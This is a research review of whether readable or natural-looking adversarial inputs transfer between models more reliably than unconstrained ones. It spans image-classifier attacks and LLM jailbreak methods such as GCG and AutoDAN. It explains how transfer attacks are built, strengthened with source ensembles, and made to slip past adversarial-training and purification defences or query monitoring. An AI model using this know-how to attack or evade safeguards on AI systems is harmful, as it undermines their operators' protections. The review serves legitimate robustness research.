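# Do human-readable adversarial inputs transfer more reliably than unconstrained ones?

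## What counts as a human-readable attack, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

An adversarial input is one chosen to make a machine-learning model behave in a way its developer did not intend. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces such inputs through attacks on spam filters in 2004 and on image classifiers in 2013. Attacks on the language models behind chatbots came later. Many adversarial inputs look unlike anything a person would write or photograph, such as a picture overlaid with static or a string of word fragments and stray punctuation. Others read as ordinary English or pass for ordinary photographs. Both kinds often work on models that the attacker didn't use to create them. Researchers call this transfer, and they disagree about whether readable inputs transfer more reliably.

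The standard image case is a panda. Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started from a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly, and nudged every pixel by the same tiny amount, up or down, in whichever direction raised the classifier's error. In symbols the change is

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),$$

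where $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's weights, $J$ its error and $\epsilon$ the size of the nudge. A person still sees a panda. The classifier's new answer is "gibbon", in the version that the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, attacked systems that answer questions about a paragraph by adding words to the paragraph and leaving the question unchanged. Their AddSent attack inserts a distracting sentence that borrows words from the question. AddAny inserts any sequence of words, grammatical or not, that a search procedure picks by repeatedly querying the system. Four systems scored between 27 and 34 out of 100 for answer accuracy under AddSent, and between 3 and 12 under AddAny. AddAny did more damage, but it also needed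 more access to the systems, including the probability that each system gave to every possible answer. These scores don't show how well either attack would work on a system it had never queried.

### Source models, target models and access

An attacker builds or optimises an attack on a source model, then tries the finished attack on a different model, called the target model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write $L_0$ for the system used to build the attack and $L$ for the system it is aimed at. The attack is direct if the two systems are the same and a transfer attack if they differ.

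The distinction matters because attackers don't always have the model's weights. The panda attack needs the gradient, which measures how the model's error changes with each pixel, and computing it requires the weights. NIST calls an attacker with full knowledge of the system "white-box" and one with little or none "black-box", with grey cases in between. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but outsiders get only outputs from the large commercial chatbots.

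A black-box attacker can still query the target and learn from its answers, though the number of queries needed varies widely. NIST reports that recent methods usually fool classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes one earlier method for natural-looking images that took hundreds of thousands of queries, and another that was considered efficient because it took just under 20,000. A provider that monitors its traffic has a decent chance of noticing so many queries.

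The alternative is to do the work somewhere else. The attacker takes a substitute model, attacks it with full access, and carries the result over to the target. Some researchers train the substitute on the target's own answers; others build one attack against several open models at once and never query the target until the end. Either way, an attacker who wants a gradient-based attack on a closed model depends on transfer. (Someone who writes prompts by hand needs no gradient. But a prompt that worked on one chatbot and then gets pasted into another is a transfer attack too, with the first chatbot as its source.)

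### Four constraints that papers run together

"Readable", "natural", "imperceptible" and "interpretable" cover at least four different constraints, though papers in this area use them as near-synonyms. An attack can meet one of these constraints and fail the rest.

The oldest is small size. A norm is a single number for how large a change is. For a change with components $\eta_1, \ldots, \eta_n$, one per pixel, the usual family is

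$$\|\eta\|_p = \left(\sum_i |\eta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

A norm-bounded perturbation can take any pattern as long as its size stays under some limit $\epsilon$. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) gives the two common ways to measure that size, $p = 2$ (Euclidean distance) and $p = \infty$ (the largest change to any single pixel). The limit makes some sense for images, because the altered picture was meant to look fine to a person, but much less sense for prompts. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that nobody inspects what goes into a chatbot, so an attacker gains little by keeping the change invisible and can use as much text as the model will accept.

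Closeness to natural data is a separate matter. Nearly every possible grid of pixels looks like static. The grids that look like photographs or handwritten digits fill a thin region of the space of possible images, which researchers call the data manifold, and an on-manifold input lies on or near it. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) found that even a tiny adversarial change takes a natural image off the manifold. They attacked classifiers of letters and digits with norm-bounded noise and then looked for the natural image closest to each result. On a synthetic set of letters, where they knew the manifold exactly, the closest natural image was almost always the original, so the noise had pushed the picture almost straight off the manifold.

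They also built attacks that stay on it, by altering the internal code from which a generative model generates an image. Those attacks made changes a person could name, such as an 8 losing its tail. They were considerably harder to find and usually changed the pixels more, so making an attack more natural can also make it larger.

For text, the usual yardstick is fluency, and the usual measure of fluency is perplexity. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a probability in light of the tokens before it. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, gives the formula for a text $W$ of $n$ tokens:

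$$\text{PPL}(W) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \Pr(w_i \mid w_{<i})\right).$$

Perplexity is one over the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens in a text. If a text has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4, which means the model's uncertainty was on average about the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. One odd token can greatly raise the perplexity of a short text. If the last token were replaced by one with a probability of 1/8,000, the product would fall to 1/64,000 and the perplexity would rise to 40.

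That sensitivity makes perplexity a decent detector of gibberish but a rather poor measure of whether a person understands something. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) demonstrates this with the small model GPT-2, which gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 136.60 and "This film is bad" 237.38. Adding a second "d" to "good" raises the first score to 1044.97, though no reader would have trouble with the sentence. Perplexity also depends on which model computes it. According to the survey, attack papers tend to use the target model itself, while defence papers tend to use one strong model throughout, so a perplexity of 50 in one paper need not match a perplexity of 50 in another.

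The last constraint is that a person can explain the input's meaning. They can say what the text asks for or what the picture shows, and give some account of why it might work, such as that it sets up a fiction or claims authority. No formula captures this. Grammatical sentences fail the test if they have no visible bearing on the request, but text doesn't have to be fluent to pass. NIST describes an attack that draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. A person sees the word at once, though the sequence of characters is nothing like prose.

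Here, a human-readable attack is one whose text is fluent, or whose image content is natural or recognisable, to a person. An unconstrained attack can take any form, even if its size is limited. The panda attack is unconstrained by this definition because the attacker added static that was limited only in size, although the picture is still recognisable. Stutz and colleagues also use "unconstrained" this way, and Jain and colleagues use it for text attacks that come out as gibberish.

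### "Unrestricted" is almost the opposite

The term "unrestricted attack" can be misleading in computer vision. It means that the attack has no norm bound, but the images are usually still supposed to look natural.

The usage goes back to *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018), which defines an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic-looking image that people label one way and the classifier another. Norm-bounded examples are a subset of these. For example, an attacker who works within a norm bound can only alter an existing stop sign slightly, but a determined attacker could manufacture a new one with a different font or a smaller face, as long as drivers still read it as a stop sign. To establish how people label the generated images, Song and colleagues showed each one to five paid online workers and took the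 majority label.

Later work kept the human requirement. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) requires an unrestricted example to stay faithful to the original image's meaning, and *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* describes the field as one of changes to colour, rotation or style. So when a vision paper reports that unrestricted attacks transfer well, the result is evidence about something close to human-readable attacks. A reader who takes "unrestricted" to mean "unconstrained" would wrongly count it as evidence that unconstrained attacks transfer well.

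Researchers often don't check properly whether their altered images look natural, so "natural-looking" in the title of an attack paper is best read as a description of the aim. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the requirement. People must give the altered image the same label as the original, and must rate it as no more "modified" than real images, within a set tolerance. The study tested six published attacks with 346 participants. Three of the attacks shifted colours and three used diffusion models, the technology behind most image generators. All six failed to meet the definition.

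### What GCG searches for

Much of the language-model evidence concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. The unconstrained attack most often used for comparison is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). GCG appends a string of tokens to the request and repeatedly swaps single tokens, guided by the source model's gradients, to raise the probability that the reply opens by agreeing. The search can put any token in the vocabulary in any position and optimizes only that probability, so nothing in it favours readable text.

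Gibberish is thus a by-product of an objective that does not constrain fluency. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) gives the same explanation for why the suffixes have no concrete meaning. In *AutoDAN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added a second objective that favours tokens to which the model assigns high probability in context. This amounts to favouring low perplexity, which they treat as readability, though the misspelt film review shows the limits of doing so.

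### Success, universality and retention

The attack success rate is the percentage of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model, and this choice can outweigh every other factor. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested one attack, translation into languages with little training data, on three models. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when success meant that the reply contained no stock refusal phrase, and 2.7% when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. The number of tries also matters, since an attack with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two success rates are comparable only if both are valid measurements of comparable quantities.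 Much of the published evidence on transfer doesn't meet that standard across papers, so comparisons within a single paper deserve more weight.

An attack is universal if it works across many requests or images on the same model. Zou and colleagues tested this by optimising a single suffix on 25 harmful requests and then trying it on 100 new ones. They did this separately for two small open models, and the suffix succeeded on 98% of the new requests with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. These figures don't measure transfer to other models, but the two properties are easy to confuse because the same paper also tested transfer.

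Retention is the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) report two examples from classifiers of handwritten digits. In one, perturbations fooled the source in 99% of cases and the target in 89%, a retention of 90%. In the other, the rates were 80% and 63%, a retention of 79%. Transfer is common but not guaranteed. The researchers also built a digit task on which attacks failed to transfer between two simple types of model, although both types were vulnerable to direct attack.

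### Three things "more reliable" can mean

Suppose researchers build three attacks and try each on the same five targets. The numbers are invented, and all but the last two columns show success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Source | Five targets | Mean on targets | Retention | Gap between best and worst target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 80, 12, 5, 3, 0 | 20 | 21% | 80 points |
| B | 80 | 55, 50, 45, 40, 35 | 45 | 56% | 20 points |
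| C | 20 | 18, 18, 18, 18, 18 | 18 | 90% | 0 points |

A is the strongest attack on its source. B is more reliable than A by every measure here, because it has a higher mean, it keeps more of its strength, and its results vary less between targets. If human-readable attacks always looked like B and unconstrained ones like A, human-readable attacks would clearly transfer more reliably.

Ranking attacks by retention alone would put C first, because it has the best retention of the three and no spread, yet it is the weakest attack on average. Retention can also rise without any improvement in transfer. Suppose someone rewrites A as fluent English, and this cuts its source score from 96 to 40 while its mean target score stays at 20. Retention rises from 21% to 50%, although the attack works no better on the targets. Because a readability constraint often reduces an attack's strength on the source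 model, higher retention is weak evidence of better transfer unless the target scores also rise.

Which sense matters depends on the attacker's situation. An attacker targeting one model cares about the score on that model, and if it is the first target in the table, A is the best choice by a wide margin. Someone who can't test beforehand, or doesn't know which model a product uses, would prefer B. The spread also depends on which targets are chosen, because almost any attack will look consistent across five close relatives of the source model. Some targets also comply without any attack. When Nguyen and colleagues sent their harmful requests unaltered, the language-model judge counted 24% of Vicuna's replies as successes, and none of Llama 2's or Qwen3's. A 30% transfer rate would therefore be a real result on Llama 2 or Qwen3, but on Vicuna it would be only six points above the rate without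 an attack.

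## Why might readability change how well an attack transfers?

An attacker who insists on readable text chooses from a smaller set of inputs than one who will take anything, and the best score in the smaller set can't exceed the best score in the larger one. If $A$ is the set of all inputs, $R$ the readable ones, and $s(x)$ the score of input $x$ on the source model, then

$$\max_{x \in R} s(x) \le \max_{x \in A} s(x).$$

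Requiring readability can't make the strongest attack on the source model any stronger, because it only shrinks the set of inputs the attacker can choose from. Real searches often miss the strongest attack, though, so a readable attack can occasionally score higher because the smaller set was easier to search. A readable attack could also score higher on the target model, because the attacker optimised only against the source. The source is a stand-in for the target, and the input that best exploits it may rely on quirks that the target lacks.

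### Overfitting to the source model

Overfitting is when a model memorises its training examples, so it does well on them and badly on new ones. A transfer attack can have the same problem, because the attacker fits an input to the source model and then needs it to work on models that weren't used in the fitting.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a candidate input's score on the source is the sum of two parts,

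$$S = C + P,$$

where $C$ is a shared effect that the input has on every model and $P$ is an effect peculiar to the source, perhaps a product of the random weights with which its training began. On a target, the same input scores $C$ plus some other peculiar effect. The attacker has no way to select for that other effect, so it averages zero, and the expected target score is just the shared part.

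Let $C$ and $P$ be independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations $\sigma_C$ and $\sigma_P$. The attacker tries 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest source score. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the shared part makes up on average a fraction $\sigma_C^2/(\sigma_C^2+\sigma_P^2)$ of any source score. The winner's expected scores are therefore

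$$\text{source} = 3.24\sqrt{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_P^2}, \qquad \text{target} = \frac{3.24\,\sigma_C^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_P^2}}.$$

| Attack | $\sigma_C$ (shared) | $\sigma_P$ (peculiar) | Source score | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1 | 3 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| Readable, with fewer quirks to exploit | 1 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Readable, with the shared effect also cut | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 |

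In the second row, requiring readability lowers the attack's source score by almost two-thirds but nearly triples its target score. Trying more candidates without that requirement is a poor substitute, since an unconstrained attacker who tried a million would reach about 15.4 on the source but only about 1.5 on the target.

The result reverses in the third row, where readability also removes most of the shared effect and the readable attack is weaker everywhere. Its retention is still higher, at 26% against 10% for the unconstrained attack. With $\sigma_P$ at 0.5, the break-even point is a $\sigma_C$ of about 0.46, so readability can cut the spread of shared effects by about half before the readable attack loses its advantage.

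The argument assumes that readability removes the quirks of individual models, and there is a decent reason to think it does. Language models train mostly on text that people wrote, and image classifiers on photographs, so training pushes different models towards the same behaviour on such inputs. It puts much less pressure on how they respond to strings and pixel patterns that never occur, which leaves more room for accidents of training. This is a reason to expect a difference, but it doesn't show how much of the effect shared across models the attacker gives up.

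An attacker can also suppress quirks without making the input readable. In the invented example, averaging the scores of four source models with independent quirks would cut $\sigma_P$ from 3 to 1.5 and raise the expected target score from 1.0 to 1.8, with no constraint on the input. Averaging thirty-six such models would match the second row. Researchers have tried several broadly similar approaches. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target* (2021) describes how most transfer attacks add extra terms and optimisation tricks to reduce overfitting to the source. Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the source model to agree with a second, independently trained one before attacking it. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations*, look for perturbations that still work when the source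 model varies slightly. So if a readable attack transfers better than an unconstrained one in a comparison using one source model, the attacker might have been able to get the same benefit another way.

### Evidence that attacks overfit

The cleanest demonstration comes from an attack that overfits on purpose. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) modifies projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. PGD repeats the panda attack in many small steps and keeps the total change within a size limit. In Nakkiran's version, each step pushes the source network towards a chosen wrong class while pushing ten other networks, of the same design but with different starting weights, towards the right one.

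Nakkiran then tried both attacks on a newly trained network that had not been used to build them. With the same limit on the change to any pixel, PGD succeeded 99.6% of the time on the source network and 52.1% on the new one, while the altered attack succeeded 98.6% and 0.8% of the time. Under a limit on Euclidean distance, the transfer rates were 82.5% for PGD and 1.7% for the altered attack. So two attacks can succeed almost equally often on the source network but transfer at very different rates.

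This supports the split between shared and peculiar effects, but it is weak evidence that readability matters. Both attacks add noise that means nothing to a person, and the ordinary one still transferred more than half the time. Nakkiran had to steer away from the shared effects deliberately to remove them. Nakkiran suggests that an ordinary gradient has a component along the data manifold, which carries real features of the wrong class, and a random component that points off it. If so, on-manifold attacks should transfer better, but the experiment didn't include any.

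Tramèr and colleagues report something similar on handwritten digits. One of their methods treats the network as exactly linear in a small region around the image and solves for an attack within it. This method found an attack for 93% of test images, but only 17% of those attacks transferred, compared with 95% for a one-step gradient attack. The low transfer rate looks like overfitting, but the size of the changes may also contribute. The more exact method can find smaller changes, and a change that only just crosses the source's decision boundary (the surface where its output changes) can fall short of the target's.

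Their measurements of those boundaries make an attack's size a serious rival to readability as an explanation for transfer. For a pair of neural networks, the source network's boundary lay on average 1.64 units from a digit in the direction of the attack, and the two networks' boundaries lay 0.32 apart. When the target had undergone adversarial training, a defence that trains a model on attacked images, the gap grew to 0.63. The attacks in these tests had length 5, enough to go well past both boundaries. For most pairs of models, including pairs of different types, the boundaries lay closer to each other than to the digit.

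A readable image attack might transfer better just because it changes the pixels more. Stutz and colleagues found that on-manifold attacks, which look natural, usually change the pixels more than norm-bounded noise does.

### Models may share features that people cannot see

The strongest reason to doubt that readability helps an attack transfer comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that photographs contain patterns that predict the right label but that people don't notice, and that models trained on similar photographs learn many of the same patterns. An attack that flips those patterns would look like noise to people but still transfer.

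Their definitions make the claim precise. A feature $f$ is any function that turns an image into a number, such as how furry it is. Take two classes with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and scale each feature to have mean zero and variance one. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that an attacker may make:

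$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed changes, usually all changes below some size. A non-robust feature is useful by the first test but fails the second. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any useful feature, even if a small change can flip it.

To test whether such features matter, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person. They took each training image, added a small perturbation that made a standard classifier predict a different class, and relabelled the image as that class. In the stricter version, a fixed rule chose the new class, so all dogs, for example, were labelled as cats. The features a person could see in the images were therefore paired with the wrong class.

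A new classifier trained on this set correctly labelled 43.7% of ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10, where guessing gets 10%, and 64.4% from a restricted version of ImageNet, a larger photograph collection. Classifiers trained on the original images got 95.3% and 96.6%. The new classifier can only have learned to do this from the perturbations, so they must contain patterns that also occur in real photographs.

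Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on mislabelled images they had made by attacking a network called ResNet-50. The better a design did on ordinary photographs after this training, the more often attacks built on ResNet-50 also fooled a normally trained network of that design. The researchers take this as a sign that attacks transfer when two models rely on the same brittle features. But five designs is a small sample, and a design that resembles ResNet-50 in other ways could score high on both measures.

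*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of several published replies, tested whether the perturbations contained faint versions of features that people can see. They did in the version of the experiment where the new labels were random: a simple linear model restricted to robust features reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary images. In the version with the fixed rule, such a model reached only 6.81%, worse than guessing. The transfer experiment used the fixed rule, so this objection does not apply to it.

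In another of the replies, Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment with perturbations built not to transfer. The new classifier got only 2.5% of ordinary images right, against 23.7% with PGD under the same size limit. Nakkiran concluded that some adversarial inputs are "just bugs", aberrations of one classifier that don't reflect any pattern in the data. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never denied this. They also pointed out that the result fits their account of transfer, because the perturbations that didn't transfer were also useless for training a new model. The extra data point fell on the trend line from their five designs.

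## Do natural-looking or interpretable image attacks transfer better between classifiers?

The better natural-looking attacks transfer more often than noise when the attacker uses one source network and targets a recent classifier. Against older networks the two transfer about equally often, and noise can transfer more often if the attacker optimises over several source networks at once. Nearly all of these results are for untargeted attacks, which succeed if the target gives any wrong label. Targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label, are much harder to transfer. The main finding about them concerns the choice of source model, not how natural the image looks.

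### Searching a generator instead of pixels

An attacker can keep adversarial images natural-looking by searching over the inputs of an image generator instead of changing pixels directly. Song and colleagues did this with a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator $g$ turns a class label $y$ and a list of random numbers $z$, the latent code, into an image. Almost any code produces an image that looks like a member of the class, so an attacker who changes only the code stays fairly close to natural images.

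To get a picture of class $y_{\text{source}}$ that a classifier $f$ labels $y_{\text{target}}$, they started from a random code $z^0$ and minimised $\mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_1\mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_2$, where the two $\lambda$s are weights. The first and third terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f(y_{\text{target}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}})),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c(y_{\text{source}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}})).$$

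The first term falls as the attacked classifier grows more confident in the wrong label. The second, $\mathcal{L}_1$, penalises codes in which any number moves more than a small amount from its starting value. Without it, the search might end at the same picture every time. The third penalises pictures that a separate classifier $c$ misclassifies. In a second version of the attack, Song and colleagues also added noise to the finished picture and optimised the noise along with the code. The noise could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

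For the transfer test, the source was a classifier of handwritten digits that had undergone adversarial training. The attack succeeded against it 85.2% of the time without noise and 85.0% with noise, counting only pictures that people still labelled as intended. The researchers then tried the pictures that people had accepted on five other classifiers. Without noise, the best transfer rate on any of them was 22.9%, and the average was 11.4%. With noise the best rate was 37.0% and the average 24.4%. (The five classifiers misread 1.6% of ordinary digits on average.)

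The less natural version of the attack transferred about twice as well, though it did no better on the source classifier. This counts against a simple rule that naturalness helps transfer, but it is only weak evidence that naturalness hurts, because the transfer test included neither an ordinary norm-bounded attack nor noise alone. The noise may have fooled some targets by itself, since 0.3 is large for a digit image and some of the targets weren't trained against it.

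Stutz and colleagues give a reason to expect natural attacks to be limited. A well-trained classifier has low error everywhere along the data manifold, so the direction that raises its error fastest points off the manifold. The gradient is therefore of little use to an attacker who has to stay on the manifold, and such an attacker can find only the images that the classifier would have got wrong anyway.

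They tested this by training classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the training set grew and ordinary test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of norm-bounded noise barely changed. The same pattern appeared on letters and digits when they built the attacks on a separate model and transferred them. Transferred attacks of both kinds succeeded much less often than direct ones.

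If on-manifold attacks are ordinary mistakes, they should transfer to models that make the same mistakes and become less effective as models improve. Noise attacks don't necessarily weaken as models improve.

### Diffusion models changed the comparison

GANs generate digits and faces well but do worse on varied photographs. Since 2023 most natural-looking attacks have used diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. An attacker can take a photograph partway back towards noise, alter the result slightly to raise the source classifier's error, and then have the diffusion model remove the remaining noise. These denoising steps tend to make the picture look more natural.

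DiffAttack, an early version from *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), transferred best of the methods in that comparison. Two other attacks without norm bounds usually did worse than noise, and the one whose images were statistically closest to real photographs hardly transferred at all. *TRAIL* (2025) reported transfer at least 7.8% higher than DiffAttack's from convolutional source networks, the older standard design for image classifiers, and 4.1% higher from vision transformers, which adapt the design behind language models.

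The most detailed recent figures come from *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine attacks on eleven ImageNet classifiers. The table shows a selection of the results, with ResNet-50 as the source model. Rates are percentages, and the figures for groups of targets are simple averages.

| Attack | What it changes | Source | Three older convolutional targets | Five newer targets | All ten targets |
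|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 7.3 | 14.6 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
| DI-FGSM | Norm-bounded noise | 100 | 72.3 | 21.2 | 40.5 |
| PI-FGSM | Norm-bounded noise | 100 | 75.6 | 30.8 | 48.7 |
| ReColorAdv | Colours | 99.2 | 56.4 | 29.5 | 39.4 |
| cAdv | Colours | 97.6 | 50.8 | 30.4 | 40.9 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion latent | 96.8 | 73.9 | 54.4 | 60.9 |
| VENOM | Diffusion latent | 100 | 40.6 | 66.7 | 55.6 |
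| IDATA | Diffusion latent | 97.7 | 76.9 | 56.4 | 62.7 |

On the older convolutional targets, the best noise attack and the best diffusion attack are within two points of each other. On the newer targets, IDATA succeeds 56.4% of the time and the better noise attack 30.8%. IDATA's higher retention (64%, against 49% for PI-FGSM) reflects a real improvement, because it succeeds more often on the targets as well as slightly less often on the source. Both colour attacks transfer about as badly as noise, so replacing the norm bound with a nominally natural change isn't enough to improve transfer.

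Noise transfers poorly to all five newer targets, which are four transformers and one convolutional network, ConvNeXt. It does just as badly on ConvNeXt as on the transformers (27.5% for PI-FGSM against 62.2% for IDATA). ConvNeXt uses design choices and training methods taken from transformers, and either could be responsible. All eleven networks classify the same kinds of photograph, so this experiment tests changes of architecture much more than changes of training data.

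The advantage holds with other source networks but varies in size. IDATA averages 65.0% from the transformer Swin-B, where PI-FGSM reaches 55.1%. From Mixer-B, a network with neither convolutions nor attention, the figures are 56.6% for IDATA and 30.9% for the better noise attack. From Inception-v3, an older convolutional network, they are only 37.6% and 32.6%. (The paper prints 43.0% and 38.7% for Inception-v3, but those averages include the source network itself.)

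Larger perceived changes don't explain why the diffusion attacks transfer better. Pan and colleagues measured change with LPIPS, which compares images by a neural network's responses and tracks human judgements of similarity better than pixel distance does. With ResNet-50 as the source, IDATA scored 0.133 and the two noise attacks scored 0.136 and 0.143, so the perceived changes were about the same size. IDATA may still have changed the pixels more, because it alters broad, smooth parts of the image, and people and perceptual scores may be less sensitive to those changes than to static.

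One result in the same paper suggests that making attacks look natural still reduces transfer slightly. IDATA confines its changes to low frequencies, meaning broad shapes and gradual shading, and the researchers argue that this improves both appearance and transfer. Removing the restriction made the images look more altered, raising LPIPS from 0.138 to 0.159, but it also raised average success from 65.0% to 67.3%.

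*AdvDiff* (2023) describes a larger trade-off of the same kind. Its original attack pushed images towards a chosen wrong label and transferred poorly. Pushing them away from the right label instead made the attack transfer much better but lowered image quality.

### A weak baseline can make the gap look enormous

*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) reports a far larger advantage. The attack generates an image from scratch and steers it towards the overlap between two classes, on the theory that classifiers take shortcuts. For example, a network that associates sharks with open water may misclassify a shark lying on sand. The attack guides a diffusion model with a text prompt that names both the true class and the wrong one, and with a gradient from the source classifier.

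With ResNet-50 as the source, the untargeted version succeeded 99.3% of the time on the source and 64.3% on average across eight other networks. PGD, the standard noise attack, succeeded 99.4% of the time on the source and 7.3% on the others. Those networks misclassified 5.7% of unaltered images, so the noise hardly transferred in this test.

But plain PGD includes nothing designed to improve transfer. Two other methods do: DI-FGSM, which randomly resizes and pads the image at each step so that the noise can't rely on exact pixel positions, and PI-FGSM. Collins and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both tested the transformer Swin-B. PGD from ResNet-50 reached 5.5% in the first paper, while DI-FGSM reached 17.7% and PI-FGSM 22.5% in the second. Swin-B misclassified 4 to 5% of unaltered images in both. The settings weren't identical, so the difference doesn't cleanly measure what those methods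 add, but results from plain PGD clearly understate how well noise can transfer.

It is also sometimes unclear whether a classifier has made a mistake. A picture that the attacker generated from a prompt for "banana and burger" may not have one right answer, so a classifier that answers "banana" isn't obviously wrong. Some of Collins and colleagues' pictures also had visible artefacts, which the diffusion model produced when they targeted randomly chosen classes with a large transformer as the source. They concede that these artefacts artificially inflated the success rate. That version of the attack transferred better than any other in the paper.

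The diffusion papers' targeted results also don't show targeted transfer, because the attack aims at a particular class but the reported success rate counts any wrong answer. The papers therefore provide good evidence that natural-looking images can make other classifiers wrong, but much less evidence that they can make those classifiers predict the class the attacker chose.

### What noise can do with several source models

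Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*, built both kinds of attack using three networks at once. They used some of the same transfer methods for both, including random resizing and momentum, which smooths the direction of the search from one step to the next. In the versions with adaptive size, they increased the attack's size until it fooled three additional held-out networks by a set margin.

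The natural-looking attack changed an image's colours and textures while trying to preserve its content. Its strongest version succeeded 95.5% of the time on the source networks and 58.3% on an ordinarily trained target. Noise attacks on the same target succeeded between 57.3% and 82.5% of the time, depending on the method. (The paper doesn't list source rates for noise alongside these, so it isn't possible to compare retention.)

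Momentum and resizing made a large difference to the natural attack too. An earlier version without them succeeded 54.2% of the time on the source networks and 12.4% on the target. For an older colour attack, the rates were 89.7% and 9.1%. A paper that compares a well-optimised attack of one kind with a poorly optimised attack of the other could therefore make either kind appear to transfer better.

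The order reversed when the target had a defence against noise. Liu and colleagues tried the finished attacks on six adversarially trained networks and four others, and measured how often each network still gave the right answer:

| Targets | Unaltered images | Strongest noise attack | Colour and texture attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six adversarially trained networks | 77% | 71% | 39% |
| Four other networks | 98% | 51% | 61% |

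Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Noise did more damage than the natural-looking attack to each of the four ordinary networks, but much less to each of the six defended ones. Adversarial training usually teaches a network to resist small pixel changes but doesn't specifically address changes of colour or texture, so a natural-looking attack bypasses the defence. Pan and colleagues found the same thing in 2026 with Mixer-B as the source. Across four adversarially trained targets, IDATA succeeded 62.8% of the time and the better noise attack 29.5%.

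Defences that clean up an image before classifying it favour natural attacks for a similar reason. DiffPure, for example, runs the image through a diffusion model to remove noise. In Pan and colleagues' tests, it cut DI-FGSM's success rate by 52.4 points and IDATA's by 6.8. The classifier behind the filter was the source network itself, so this difference isn't evidence of transfer, but it would look like transfer to anyone who tested the attacks only on a defended product.

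Carefully fitted noise can do well, as a 2021 competition on "unrestricted" attacks shows. Contestants altered 5,000 ImageNet photographs without access to the models they had to fool, and human referees scored the results for meaning and image quality. Although the rules set no norm bound, Liu and colleagues entered norm-bounded noise, built and checked on ensembles of eight networks each, and came first out of 1,559 teams.

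These results are four to five years old, and the newest comparisons don't update them. Pan and colleagues' two noise baselines date from around 2019 and 2020, and both used one source network at a time. In their tables, diffusion attacks beat such noise on modern classifiers. The tables don't cover whether diffusion attacks would also beat noise built on several modern classifiers at once, which is probably the comparison that matters most to an attacker who can download as many models as they like.

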